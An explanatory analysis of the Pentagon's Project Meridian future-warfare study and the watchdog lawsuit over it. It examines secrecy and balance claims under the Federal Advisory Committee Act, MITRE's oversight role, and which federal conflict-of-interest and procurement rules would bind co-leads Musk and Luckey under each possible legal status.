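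Even if the Pentagon disclosed Musk's and Luckey's official status, some questions about their finances would remain. House Democrats complained in 2025 that Musk, despite his government position, had avoided the public financial disclosures that senior officials must file. Similarly, the Pentagon could disclose Luckey's exact role without the public being able to see how much of Anduril he owns.

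### Missing safeguards in the memo

Critics also pointed out that Hegseth set no ethics safeguards in the memo that created the project. He did not require the co-leads to disclose their holdings, recuse themselves from matters involving their companies, or refrain from sharing what they learn with their companies' sales teams.

The memo doesn't mention safeguards, but that is weak evidence that none exist. It is four paragraphs long, and Turse found little in it beyond the declaration that the US must "dominate" new kinds of warfare. An order to start a study would not normally contain the study's ethics rules, which might be in a contract, a nondisclosure agreement or a lawyer's letter to each member. The Pentagon has since told NPR that MITRE applies safeguards.

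The timing still raises a fair concern, because the group held its first meeting on the day Hegseth signed the memo. Any rules on conflicts needed to be in place by then, since later recusal cannot undo a discussion or make an executive forget useful information. The critics have not shown that a co-lead took part in something a proper safeguard would have prevented, but they have identified a risk that the Pentagon could largely resolve by publishing the rules and the date they took effect.

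### Secrecy

The three watchdog groups' most direct legal accusation is about secrecy. Sherman said that the Pentagon is "legally barred from getting advice in secret" from contractors with such conflicts, and that Meridian was doing exactly that. He based this on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires many outside advisory groups to hold public meetings and keep public records. Turse and Raw Story made a milder complaint, reporting that officials had revealed very little about how the project would work.

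Hegseth announced the co-leads in a public speech, so Raw Story was wrong to say he had "quietly tapped" them. Bryant's remark that nobody was trying to hide the arrangement is closer to the truth. The critics have a stronger case when they object to the closed meetings and the lack of published records since the announcement.

The Pentagon could publish the members' financial interests, the recusal rules and the meeting dates without revealing anything about a weapon. It could also list the topics on which each co-lead stepped aside, describing the classified ones in general terms. This information would let outsiders judge the conflicts of interest. The natural defense of secrecy is that planning future weapons in public would help America's enemies. That is convincing for discussions of what a missile can do or where US forces are weak, but it is a poor reason to withhold all of this information.

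### A panel without skeptics

The watchdogs also object that the panel has no skeptics of AI weapons. Munilla said the weapons industry has long sold the Pentagon costly systems that "overpromise and underdeliver", and that adding more industry leaders would pull policy further toward corporate priorities. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen predicts more spending on AI-enabled weapons, which he argued would make the world more dangerous and take money from domestic needs.

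Weissman objects partly to the policy itself, so someone who thinks the US needs more autonomous weapons to deter China will see less wrong with a panel that favors them. Munilla's point about overpromising applies regardless of one's view of military spending, since even a strong supporter of autonomous weapons should want somebody to ask whether they will work as advertised.

The groups say the panel's membership breaks the law because FACA requires balanced membership. The panel is supposed to study how to build better weapons and to identify which technologies the military will need. A defender could fairly say that the design work does not need members who oppose building weapons, but skeptics could help identify what the military will need, for example by pointing out that a cheap drone might stop working once an enemy learned to jam its signals. MITRE's analysts and the military services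 may supply some of this criticism, but the public cannot tell how much they have supplied or whether the co-leads have listened.

Terrill (2026), in *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*, writes that the watchdogs think defense executives shouldn't be shaping the military's priorities. Their stated demands are narrower and wouldn't necessarily remove Musk or Luckey. Sherman said the project must comply with the law or stop, and Munilla asked the Pentagon to add independent members who represent the public interest.

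POGO also asked for a seat on the panel and says the Pentagon never answered. The request supports its claim that it wants to change the panel as well as attack it, though POGO had little to lose by asking. The lack of an answer is weaker evidence than a refusal that the Pentagon chose to exclude critics, since an office working to a 120-day deadline may just have been slow. One POGO representative among more than a dozen other members could not have controlled the recommendations, but could have read the drafts, asked Musk and Luckey about their companies' interests and recorded a dissent.

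## How the Pentagon responded

The Pentagon has answered the objections mainly by citing MITRE's role in the project. In early October, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for Project Meridian's analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. The department did not tell NPR whether Musk and Luckey are special government employees or contractors.

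### The statements in order

On 30 September the Pentagon drew attention to the co-leads. Hegseth called them "three of our nation's best minds" in his speech, as quoted in Waldman's (2026) hostile opinion piece, *“Project Meridian” is the stuff of satire*. In its press release, the Pentagon described the three men as co-directing the study. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, which follows the release closely, does not mention MITRE. The department also posted on X a photograph of the group's first meeting.

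On 2 October, MITRE announced that the Pentagon had commissioned it to lead the project, according to The Dispute Index, and it also described Gingrich, Musk and Luckey as co-directing the work. MITRE, which manages the study, thus confirmed the co-leads' title that Hegseth had used in his speech two days earlier. Its announcement also left the project with two sets of leaders, since an organization commissioned to lead a study would normally choose its own directors.

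The spokesperson then gave NPR a written statement for its 6 October story. The department also said one of MITRE's research centers would manage the study and write the final report. These statements shifted the emphasis from the co-leads to MITRE, but the Pentagon did not invent MITRE's role to satisfy critics, since Hegseth had already told Michael in his memo to work through a partner organization.

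CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued on 2 November, and The Dispute Index found no public reply from the department by the following day. The department had had only a day to respond, and agencies often decline to discuss lawsuits, so its silence is almost no evidence of its position.

Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that the memo describes the panel's work differently (*Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026). He is partly right, because Hegseth put three named people in charge, which is an odd way to order a service from a contractor. But the memo's instruction to use a partner organization supports the Pentagon's account. Amey also has a reason to stress the mismatch, because POGO is a plaintiff and MITRE's role could affect whether the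 panel falls under FACA.

### Musk's and Luckey's status

The department did not answer NPR's question about status, though one sentence would have been enough. It may not have finished the paperwork by 6 October, less than a week after the announcement, and it may also have wanted to avoid taking a legal position. The group had already met, so Musk and Luckey had begun advising the Pentagon in some capacity.

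The spokesperson's reference to MITRE's safeguards makes it somewhat more likely that Musk and Luckey are working through MITRE or as private advisers, rather than as special government employees. When someone becomes a special government employee, the agency's own ethics officials normally review their finances and advise them on recusal. If Musk and Luckey had that status, the Pentagon could have reassured critics by citing its ethics office. The reference is far from proof, since the spokesperson may have mentioned MITRE simply because it manages the project.

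### What a federally funded research center is

MITRE began in 1958 as an offshoot of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory that was designing air defenses. A federal agency sponsors each of MITRE's federally funded research and development centers and approves the work the center takes on. MITRE says its engineering work supports those agencies' missions.

The government uses such centers when it needs long-term technical expertise that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can supply as well. They are valuable partly because they don't sell the equipment they assess. The Aerospace Corporation, for example, runs a center that advises the Space Force on rockets and satellites. The corporation doesn't build rockets, so its engineers can warn that one isn't ready to fly without losing a sale.

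The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, requires a center to operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence". The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage, and must disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. In return, it can get unusually wide access to government data, including sensitive material and government suppliers' confidential information. It may not use that access to compete with private firms.

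This rule makes the Pentagon's response somewhat more credible. MITRE doesn't make drones, missiles or satellites, so it won't win a production contract whatever the study recommends. The recommendations might bring it more research work, but that is a much smaller interest than SpaceX's or Anduril's.

However, the rule applies to MITRE, and no public account describes Musk or Luckey as MITRE staff. MITRE could be free of conflicts even if the people directing its study had large ones. The rule also requires disclosure to the sponsor, so MITRE could comply by telling only the Pentagon about its safeguards.

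Public accounts do not name the center in charge of Meridian. It is most likely the National Security Engineering Center, which MITRE runs for the Pentagon. If so, the Pentagon is sponsoring a study that will recommend its own future purchases. That is normal for such a center, and it would be a problem only if the Pentagon wanted a particular answer.

### From choosing members to signing the report

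The official statements explain some steps of the study and leave others open.

| Step | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Hegseth named the co-leads | Who chose the rest of the panel |
| Setting the questions | Hegseth set a very broad scope | Who decides which wars and weapons to examine |
| Gathering evidence | MITRE is responsible for the analysis, and the military services must be ready to connect their research to it | What the co-leads can see, and whether their companies supply evidence |
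| Drafting | A MITRE center writes the final report | Whether panel members draft any of it |
| Changing the draft | No official account covers this step | Whether the co-leads, Michael or Hegseth can alter or block a conclusion |
| Signing | The findings go to Hegseth | Whose names go on the report, and whether it can include dissents |

MITRE had little or no say over who would lead the study. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the co-leads two days before MITRE announced its role. MITRE may have joined the planning earlier and suggested some of the other members, but a contractor is very unlikely to have chosen Musk, Luckey and Gingrich for him.

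The rules for changing the draft probably matter most. Suppose MITRE's analysts conclude that the Air Force would do better to buy longer-range missiles for its existing jets than several hundred autonomous aircraft, and Luckey disagrees. If the analysts have the final word, their conclusion stays in and Luckey can record a dissent, but if the co-leads must approve the text, the analysts have to persuade them, compromise or drop the point. The analysts might not even write it down, because people often soften a conclusion in advance when they know a powerful reader will reject it, and the drafts would not show that this had happened.

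Who signs the report could have a similar effect. MITRE can contradict the co-leads in a report that it alone signs. If all three co-leads must also sign, each can threaten to refuse, and the 28 January deadline would give them leverage even without a formal veto.

Officials could still affect the public version after MITRE finishes writing, because the Pentagon decides which assessments go into the classified annex.

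### What safeguards could do

A manager has several ways to control a conflict of interest, and the Pentagon's assurance could refer to any of them.

Disclosure comes first because the other safeguards depend on it. MITRE could ask each member to list jobs, investments and pending bids, and to update the list if anything changes. Pending bids are easy to overlook because a company's existing contracts are often public, but outsiders may not know which contracts it hopes to win next year. MITRE's lawyers could use a private list to spot conflicts, and publishing it would also let outsiders check the lawyers' work.

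Under a recusal rule, Luckey could, for instance, leave the room when the panel discussed drones and receive none of the related papers. MITRE could make recusal more workable in such a broad study by dividing it into narrow topics and putting a different person in charge of each. But someone would still have to rank the priorities overall, and a co-lead who had stayed out of the chapter on drones could push drones up the list at that stage.

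In an outside review, people with no stake in the result read the draft before it is final. They can ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the authors ignored cheaper alternatives. MITRE could recruit retired officers, university engineers or staff from another research center. But reviewers need time, and the study has little left for review because it must cover the whole future of warfare in 120 days.

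Limits on information would address the advantage that SpaceX and Anduril could gain over competitors. MITRE could withhold from the co-leads unpublished budget plans and anything that other companies had supplied in confidence. This is especially important at a federally funded center, where MITRE's analysts may be able to consult the costs or test results of Anduril's competitors. Those competitors would reasonably object if Luckey could read them too. A nondisclosure agreement would help less than withholding the documents, because it would mainly stop Luckey from sharing them.

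The public accounts do not specify which of these safeguards MITRE uses, when it adopted them, who enforces them or whether they cover the co-leads. Organizations like MITRE have conflict-of-interest rules for their own employees, and the spokesperson's statement would be accurate if it referred only to those rules. It would also be accurate if MITRE had banned Musk from every discussion of space, so outsiders can learn very little from it.

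The Pentagon and MITRE may have a much stronger system than they have described, but that becomes harder to assume with each week they don't publish its rules.

### Whether MITRE can restrain the co-leads

MITRE's independence is arguably enough. It controls the writing, which gives its staff considerable power over the study, because Musk and Luckey are busy and unlikely to spend much of the autumn checking cost models. MITRE's analysts will probably do much of the work in the report without either man present, and a co-lead who wanted to overturn a finding would have to argue with people who knew the evidence better.

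MITRE also has a reputation to protect. Several federal agencies rely on it because they believe its advice is impartial, and a report that seemed to promote SpaceX and Anduril could damage that trust for years. Defenders could add that the co-leads' interests are public, so analysts who know that Luckey sells autonomous weapons can discount his enthusiasm for them.

The first objection is that MITRE has limited power over Musk. Hegseth chose the co-leads himself and praised them in public, and his department funds MITRE's defense work. MITRE can argue with Musk, refuse to write a sentence or complain to Michael, but it can't dismiss Musk. If Michael or Hegseth took Musk's side, MITRE's remaining option would be to quit a study it had publicly agreed to lead.

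The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which Michael now heads and which oversees Meridian, can drop a MITRE project without much warning, as it did in 2019. MITRE had for years managed the contract for JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the government on defense. The office let that contract end, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in to keep the group going. The Pentagon gave economic reasons, and the episode doesn't show that it was punishing unwelcome advice.

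In spring 2025, while Musk was leading DOGE, MITRE announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia after the administration canceled some of its contracts. Nobody has shown that this affects how its analysts treat Musk now, but it gives MITRE an obvious reason to avoid a public quarrel with him.

A subtler worry is that MITRE may already agree with much of what the Pentagon's leaders want. In April, MITRE hosted senior figures from the department, industry and the policy world for two days to discuss the department's overhaul of how it buys weapons, according to its *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026). MITRE wrote that complex compliance requirements and exhausting procurement had long stifled innovation, and described the overhaul as a shift toward "speed and execution". Newer companies such as SpaceX and Anduril would probably welcome that shift. This is weak evidence of bias, though,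 because people with no stake in either company often complain about slow procurement too, and bringing officials and contractors together is an ordinary part of MITRE's job.

MITRE's role probably protects well against crude favoritism. Its analysts would notice a recommendation to buy a particular Anduril drone without comparing it with others, and they would have strong professional reasons to resist it. They are less able to resist a slanted choice of topics, because Hegseth assigned the co-leads to direct the study. An honest analysis can still favor the co-leads' companies if it covers the wrong set of options.

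Even if MITRE had complete control over the report, Musk and Luckey could still learn about the military's plans in meetings, unless MITRE also controlled what they saw and heard there.

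## Which conflict-of-interest rules apply to Musk and Luckey

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to give official advice on certain matters that affect their own finances, but the ban does not cover outsiders who advise the government. Musk and Luckey could therefore face strict rules or very few for the same work on Project Meridian, depending on their legal status. The Pentagon did not answer when McQue and Bowman asked what that status was.

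Musk and Luckey could be special government employees, representatives of their industry on an advisory committee, contractors or consultants to MITRE, or unpaid outside advisers. Their statuses could differ. The Pentagon can't determine either man's status just by choosing a label, because government lawyers look at the work a person does.

### What section 208 prohibits

Section 208 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, is the main conflict-of-interest law for the executive branch. Richard Painter had this law in mind when he warned Musk about DOGE in 2025. A prosecutor would have to prove several elements to convict Musk or Luckey under it.

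To be covered, a person must be an officer or employee of the executive branch. The text in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 208* expressly includes special government employees. Section 202 of the same title defines them as people whom the government has "retained, designated, appointed, or employed" for temporary duties, "with or without compensation", so working for free does not exempt someone. Hegseth arguably designated Musk and Luckey when he named them co-leads, though lawyers would normally also look for a formal appointment.

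The employee must take part in the matter "personally and substantially". Under *§ 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, people can do this by making a recommendation or giving advice, so the co-leads could be covered even if they only advise and others award the contracts. *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*, a regulation from the Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics rules for the executive branch, interprets the statute. It says that personal participation includes actively supervising a subordinate, and that substantial participation means involvement of real significance to the matter. An employee's influence on the matter counts for more than the hours spent on it, and approving a single critical step can be enough. Luckey would probably meet both tests if he rewrote a draft chapter on drones, but he might not if he attended one meeting and left the rest to MITRE's analysts.

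The matter must also be a "particular matter", which is the hardest element to apply to Meridian. The regulation limits the term to deliberations, decisions or actions that focus on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. It excludes broad policy options that affect a large and diverse group. In one of the regulation's examples, a bill to reform the whole health care system is not a particular matter, but writing the rules for a section of it that limits drug prices is, because those rules focus on pharmaceutical companies.

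Another of the regulation's examples is closer to Meridian. Officials discussing how the United States should respond to the invasion of an ally are not dealing with a particular matter, because they are weighing the interests of the whole country. The discussion becomes a particular matter once they consider whether to shut down one company's oil facilities in the war zone.

A study of warfare from underground to the space near the Moon looks like the general discussion in that example. A forecast by the co-leads that future wars will depend on large numbers of cheap weapons would affect almost every defense company, as well as troops, taxpayers and allies, so it is probably not a particular matter, even if it suits Anduril. Advice to expand Anduril's existing Air Force contract would clearly be a particular matter.

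Many of Meridian's recommendations are likely to fall in between. Advice to buy several hundred more autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighter jets names no company, but the few companies that could build them are probably a discrete and identifiable class. Advice to buy more rocket launches would focus on an even smaller group, since SpaceX has a near-monopoly on US launches.

The Pentagon could argue that the study is a single broad policy exercise, so no part of it requires recusal. The example of the invaded ally suggests otherwise, because whether officials must recuse themselves changes partway through a single discussion. It would be safer for ethics lawyers to review Meridian topic by topic. A co-lead could then speak freely about the general nature of future wars and leave when the discussion turned to a particular kind of aircraft.

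Finally, the employee must know that they have a financial interest in the matter, and the matter must have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest. The statute treats some other interests as the employee's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child and any organization the employee serves as an officer, director or employee. SpaceX's interests therefore count as Musk's for as long as he runs it, even if he sells all his shares.

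The phrase "direct and predictable effect" comes from the regulation. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the decision and the financial gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes much later. It is not direct if it depends on events that are speculative or unrelated to the matter. An effect is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen, even if the amount is unknown.

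This element would give Musk and Luckey a respectable defense. Before Anduril could earn anything from a recommendation on aircraft, Hegseth would have to accept it, Congress would have to fund it, and Anduril would have to win the competition. A separate ethics regulation gives the example of an employee who reviews proposals for a computer system when a company he owns has submitted one. The award will directly affect him whoever wins, but his company has already bid and the government is about to choose. Meridian comes much earlier in the process, so a prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the two men advised enlarging a program in which Anduril already has a contract than if they advised creating a new one.

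Under section 216, a violation can bring up to one year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful, along with a fine. The Justice Department can instead sue for a civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation or the amount the person received for the prohibited conduct, whichever is greater. Watchdog groups cannot enforce section 208, which helps explain why CREW, Public Citizen and POGO are suing under a different law. The Justice Department may be reluctant to prosecute men whom the defense secretary chose. But the usual time limit for federal crimes is five years, so a later administration could bring a case over Meridian until early 2032.

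### If they are special government employees

Congress created the category of "special government employee" in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts for short periods without making them give up their regular jobs. A special government employee may serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

The 130-day limit applies to days worked, regardless of how long the study lasts. An adviser who worked on Meridian one day a week would use about 17 of those days. Under Office of Government Ethics guidance, a day with only a few hours of work generally counts as a full day. Even a co-lead who worked all 120 calendar days of the study would stay under the limit. Musk's work for DOGE ended more than a year before Meridian began, so those days would not count toward the new total.

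The agency must estimate the number of days in advance and in good faith. If it expected to need someone for more than 130 days, that person would be a regular employee, subject to stricter rules. Musk and Luckey therefore could not avoid section 208 by working more than 130 days, or by working very few, because it applies from the first day.

Special government employees normally report their investments, outside jobs and other interests to their agency's ethics officials, and most of these reports are confidential. The Ethics in Government Act requires a public report from people in senior positions who serve more than 60 days in a calendar year. Meridian has 93 days in 2026, so a co-lead would have to work on about two-thirds of them to pass that threshold. An unpaid adviser's position also might not count as senior, because the test depends partly on pay. Luckey could quite possibly be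 a special government employee without the public seeing the size of his stake in Anduril.

Special government employees must recuse themselves from particular matters that would affect their finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Ethics rules also prohibit them from using nonpublic government information for private gain. This prohibition would address the worry that SpaceX or Anduril could learn the military's plans before their competitors. But it would be hard to enforce, because it is difficult to tell whether an executive hired engineers because of something heard in a meeting or as an ordinary business decision.

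Section 205 of the criminal code would also limit what Musk and Luckey could do for their own companies. Special government employees may not represent anyone before the government on a contract or similar matter they worked on in their government role. Once they have served an agency for more than 60 days in the previous 365, they may not represent anyone on any such matter pending there. For Musk, that would mean staying out of SpaceX's contract negotiations with the Pentagon, though other SpaceX executives could still conduct them. This might be a bigger practical burden for him than recusal from parts of the study.

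### Waivers and exemptions

An agency can let an employee work on a matter despite a conflict. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guidance page from the Office of Government Ethics, describes two kinds of individual waiver.

The official who appoints an employee can issue a waiver under section 208(b)(1) after the employee fully discloses the interest. According to PocketLaw's *Section 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, the official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the employee's work for the government. Hegseth would find this difficult to certify for Musk, who owns a multibillion-dollar stake in SpaceX. Hegseth could argue that one recommendation would barely change the value of such a large company, but Musk also runs SpaceX, so his interest in its success goes well beyond the value of his shares.

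Section 208(b)(3) sets an easier test for a waiver, but only for special government employees who serve on an advisory committee under FACA. The official granting the waiver must first review the person's financial disclosure report. The official must then certify that the need for the person's services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest", according to *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*. Hegseth could admit that Musk's stake was enormous and still grant this waiver because few people know as much about launching satellites.

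Agencies can also limit a waiver. According to the guidance, ethics officials often let an employee work on broad matters but require recusal from those involving specific companies. Under such a waiver, Luckey could help decide how much the Pentagon should invest in autonomous aircraft but would stay out of any discussion of Anduril's contracts or its rivals' products. That would be a sensible compromise for Meridian, although Luckey could still influence general priorities that might benefit Anduril.

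Agencies must release these waivers on request, according to the summary of the law in PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. If Musk or Luckey has one, a reporter could learn from it, among other things, his status and which topics the Pentagon thought risky. The Pentagon could withhold some confidential financial details.

Some interests are exempt without an individual waiver, including diversified mutual funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares. The Office of Government Ethics set out these exemptions in *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996). Musk's SpaceX holding is far too large to qualify, and Anduril's shares do not trade publicly.

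A separate exemption lets special government employees on FACA committees work on a particular matter that affects their outside employer, as long as it affects the employer only as one member of a wider class. In the regulation's example, a chemist whose drug company is developing an AIDS vaccine may help write standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards will affect every developer in the same way.

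Meridian seems similar to that example, since a recommendation on autonomous aircraft would affect Anduril along with other manufacturers. The exemption covers only interests that come from a person's outside job, such as a salary, and not shares. An Anduril engineer with no shares might therefore be able to rely on it, but Luckey, who owns part of the company, would need a waiver as well.

### If the panel is not an advisory committee

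According to The Dispute Index, the three watchdog groups say the panel is an advisory committee operating without a charter. The Pentagon could reply that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, perhaps because MITRE runs the study. That argument could help it in court but would make its ethics position harder to defend if Musk and Luckey are special government employees.

Both the waiver under section 208(b)(3) and the exemption for outside jobs apply only if the panel is a FACA committee. If it isn't, Hegseth would have to use section 208(b)(1) and certify that Musk's and Luckey's interests were too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their service. Otherwise, they would have to recuse themselves from every particular matter that affected their companies. The Pentagon would have difficulty telling a court that the panel is not a FACA committee while relying on a waiver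 meant for members of one.

Critics would worry most if Musk and Luckey were not employees at all, because the same reply would then leave them with very few obligations. Neither Section 208 nor FACA's rules on openness and balance would apply to them.

### If they represent an industry

Some advisory committee members serve as representatives of an outside group, such as a union, farmers or an industry, and the agency expects them to argue for that group. Since everyone knows whose interests they represent, the government does not treat them as employees. They don't have to recuse themselves or file financial disclosures under the employee ethics laws, and section 208 does not apply to them. The agency can remove a representative who behaves badly from the committee.

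Representative status would be convenient for Musk and Luckey, but it fits them poorly. Hegseth chose them as two of the nation's "best minds", which suggests that he wants their own judgment, and he did not name any group they would speak for. A representative of the weapons industry would also have to speak for its older manufacturers, and Luckey has built Anduril to take business from them. The role makes even less sense for someone in charge of the study, because a committee normally listens to its representatives but does not let one of them direct the work.

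The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, warned in 2004 that some agencies had classified experts as representatives even though they wanted the experts' independent advice. As a result, those experts did not go through the usual ethics review. The Pentagon's standing boards, such as the Defense Science Board, offer a better model because their charters generally make outside members special government employees.

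Representative status also requires a committee. If the Pentagon denies that Meridian's panel is a committee, it can hardly claim that Musk and Luckey serve on it as industry representatives.

### If they work for MITRE

Musk and Luckey might instead have an agreement with MITRE, individually or through their companies. They would then be working for a contractor, and section 208 would not apply unless they were also government employees. MITRE's duty to be free of conflicts would not automatically apply to them.

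The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has rules on personal conflicts of interest for contractor staff whose work is closely tied to the government's purchasing decisions, including advising on what it should buy. Self-employed consultants can count as contractor staff under these rules. Meridian's task of identifying the weapons the military needs could well qualify as such work, though MITRE might argue that a study of future warfare comes too early to count as purchasing advice.

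If the rules apply, MITRE must collect information about each person's finances and keep people off work in which they have a conflict. It must also prohibit them from using nonpublic information for personal gain and have each person sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27, and 45*. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, proposed a permanent version of this part in June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information*.

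On paper, these duties resemble those of a government employee, but the disclosures go to MITRE, and the public has no right to see them. The penalties are also much milder. MITRE could take a consultant off the project, and the government could withhold payment or end the contract, but failing to recuse would not by itself lead to prison. If Luckey's help came through a large enough subcontract with Anduril, the company would have to screen its own founder for conflicts.

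### If they are unpaid outside advisers

Officials often ask executives for their opinions. A chief executive who shares an opinion on drones with a general over lunch does not become a government employee and has no duty to disclose investments or recuse themselves.

A few other laws would still apply, including the Procurement Integrity Act. It bars anyone from knowingly obtaining a competitor's bid, or the government's private evaluation of bids, before the government awards the contract. Anyone who does so in exchange for something of value, or to gain an advantage in the competition, can face up to five years in prison. But the act protects only information about particular purchases, so it would do little to stop Musk from learning which threats worry the Space Force most.

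Musk and Luckey do more than offer opinions, which creates a difficulty for the Pentagon. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, considered a similar problem in 1977. An informal adviser to the president had begun to coordinate the administration's work on one issue and to call and chair meetings of government employees. The office concluded that the adviser was not an employee when giving the president general advice, but should have been a special government employee for the coordinating work.

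By that reasoning, Musk and Luckey look more like employees than like executives at a lunch. Hegseth chose them to lead an official study with a deadline, and he told every military service to be ready to connect its research to the project. But MITRE manages the study, and no official account says that the co-leads can give orders to government staff. The Pentagon could plausibly call them outside advisers if they mostly attend meetings and comment on MITRE's drafts, but that label would be much harder to defend if they run the meetings and assign the work.

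Courts do not have to follow the 1977 opinion. A prosecutor would also hesitate to charge someone after the Pentagon's lawyers had assured them, perhaps in writing, that they were not an employee. Calling Musk and Luckey unpaid advisers might therefore protect them in practice even if the label were legally wrong.

### Whether SpaceX and Anduril could lose the right to compete

The FAR also has rules on organizational conflicts of interest. A company that advised the government on a purchase may have to stay out of the later competition.

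The FAR Council is rewriting the whole regulation. It first issued interim text to replace each part and is now turning that text into permanent rules, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. On 18 September 2026, less than two weeks before the Quantico speech, it published proposals that included a new Part 9, which contains the rules on organizational conflicts (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). Many agencies have meanwhile signed contracts with the interim terms, according to *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, while older contracts may still carry the original ones. Which version applies should make little difference to Meridian, because the interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, largely keeps the rules in the codified *Subpart 9.5*.

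Lawyers divide organizational conflicts of interest into three types. Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a competition it then enters. Impaired objectivity arises when a company's other business could bias its advice, for example when it evaluates its own product. Unequal access to information arises when government work gives a company useful facts that its competitors cannot see.

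These names come from case law. In an earlier proposal, the Pentagon traced the types to a 1995 decision about Aetna Government Health Plans. In January 2025, the FAR Council proposed moving the rules to a new subpart and defining the types there (Federal Register, 2025). The interim rewrite left those changes out, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, and the council plans to issue a policy later. The current text therefore has rules against all three types without using their names.

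The most relevant provision on biased ground rules concerns work statements, which describe what the government wants a contractor to do. A contractor generally may not supply a system if it helped prepare the work statement or provided material "leading directly, predictably, and without delay" to one. If Luckey, working through Anduril on a MITRE subcontract, specified the range, speed and payload of a new aircraft, and the Air Force copied those figures into its request for bids, Anduril could be barred from supplying the aircraft.

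A general recommendation to buy more autonomous aircraft would be very unlikely to trigger the rule, because the Air Force would have to decide what it wanted and the request for bids might be a year or more away. The rule also has three exceptions, each of which could help Musk's or Luckey's company. A contractor may still supply the system if it is the only source, if it took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped to prepare the work statement. SpaceX might be the only source for some launches. Anduril is already developing a fighter-like drone. Meridian's panel includes people from several contractors, so one company's conflict could matter less.

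Two examples in the regulation show when a company is barred from a later contract and when it only faces limits on using information. In the first, a company defines the detailed performance that an agency will require of rocket fuels, and both sides know that the agency will use the results to choose a supplier. The company cannot be awarded that follow-on contract. In the second, which looks much more like Meridian, a company studies the use of lasers in communications and sees confidential information from firms doing research in the field. It may keep selling lasers, but it must protect that information and may not use it to supply lasers to the government.

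Under the laser example, SpaceX and Anduril could still compete, but they would need enforceable limits on how they used confidential data that rivals had given MITRE. Those limits would do less to prevent an advantage from early knowledge of the Pentagon's own plans, which are not any company's secret. A contracting officer could decide that such knowledge had given a company an unfair advantage, but would need evidence of what the company had learned.

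The specific rule on impaired objectivity covers contractors that evaluate bids, including their own, and Meridian has no bids to evaluate. But the regulation's underlying aim is to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment", and officials are supposed to look for conflicts beyond the situations it lists. If Luckey compared Anduril's aircraft with a rival's in work for MITRE, the Pentagon would have good reason to act even without a formal competition.

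All of these rules work best when a company has a contract connected to the study. *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* quotes the 2025 definition of biased ground rules, which also refers to a company or its affiliate performing government work. If Musk is an unpaid adviser, SpaceX can say that it did no contract work for Meridian. Competitors could reply that Musk controls SpaceX, and that the FAR's definition of affiliates includes individuals who control a company. That argument is stronger for Musk, who holds a large majority of SpaceX's votes, than for Luckey, whose share of Anduril's votes is not public. SpaceX's competitors would still have to show that Musk himself was working under a contract.

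Officials have a lot of discretion. They must give the contract to the winning bidder unless they find a conflict that they can't avoid or reduce. Any restriction has to end on a set date or at an identifiable event, and officials should limit it to the system in question. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant may not supply parts for the powerplant but may supply the submarine's navigation equipment. The head of the agency, in this case Hegseth, can also waive the rules in writing if applying them would not serve the government's interest.

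SpaceX and Anduril are therefore very unlikely to be barred from whole fields such as satellites or drones because of Meridian. At most, one of them might have to sit out a competition that grew directly out of its leader's work on the project. A losing bidder could ask the Government Accountability Office or a court to review an award, but would need hard facts about what Musk or Luckey did. Meridian's closed meetings and classified annex would make those facts difficult to find.

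### One recommendation under each status

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to Luckey if he helped draft a recommendation that the Air Force buy several hundred more autonomous aircraft. It assumes that the recommendation is narrow enough to be a particular matter and that it would affect Anduril directly and predictably. Luckey's lawyers could dispute these assumptions. Musk would have a better defense, because SpaceX might sell satellite links or software for the aircraft but doesn't make them.

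| Luckey's status | Financial disclosure | Can he help draft it? | Penalty for breaking the rules | Anduril's later bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | To the Pentagon, usually in confidence | Only with a waiver | Up to one year in prison, or five if willful; fines or civil penalties | Anduril can probably bid, but Luckey may not represent it on a contract he worked on for the government |
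| Industry representative | None under the employee ethics laws | Yes, as an open advocate for the industry | None under section 208; the Pentagon can remove him | Anduril can probably bid |
| Contractor or consultant to MITRE | To MITRE, if the rules on personal conflicts cover the work | Only if MITRE can manage the conflict, where those rules apply | Removal from the project or other contract remedies | Anduril could face a bar if his work led directly to the Air Force's requirements and no exception applied |
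| Unpaid outside adviser | None | Yes | None under section 208, unless his work makes him an employee in practice | Anduril can probably bid, unless officials find that it gained an unfair advantage |

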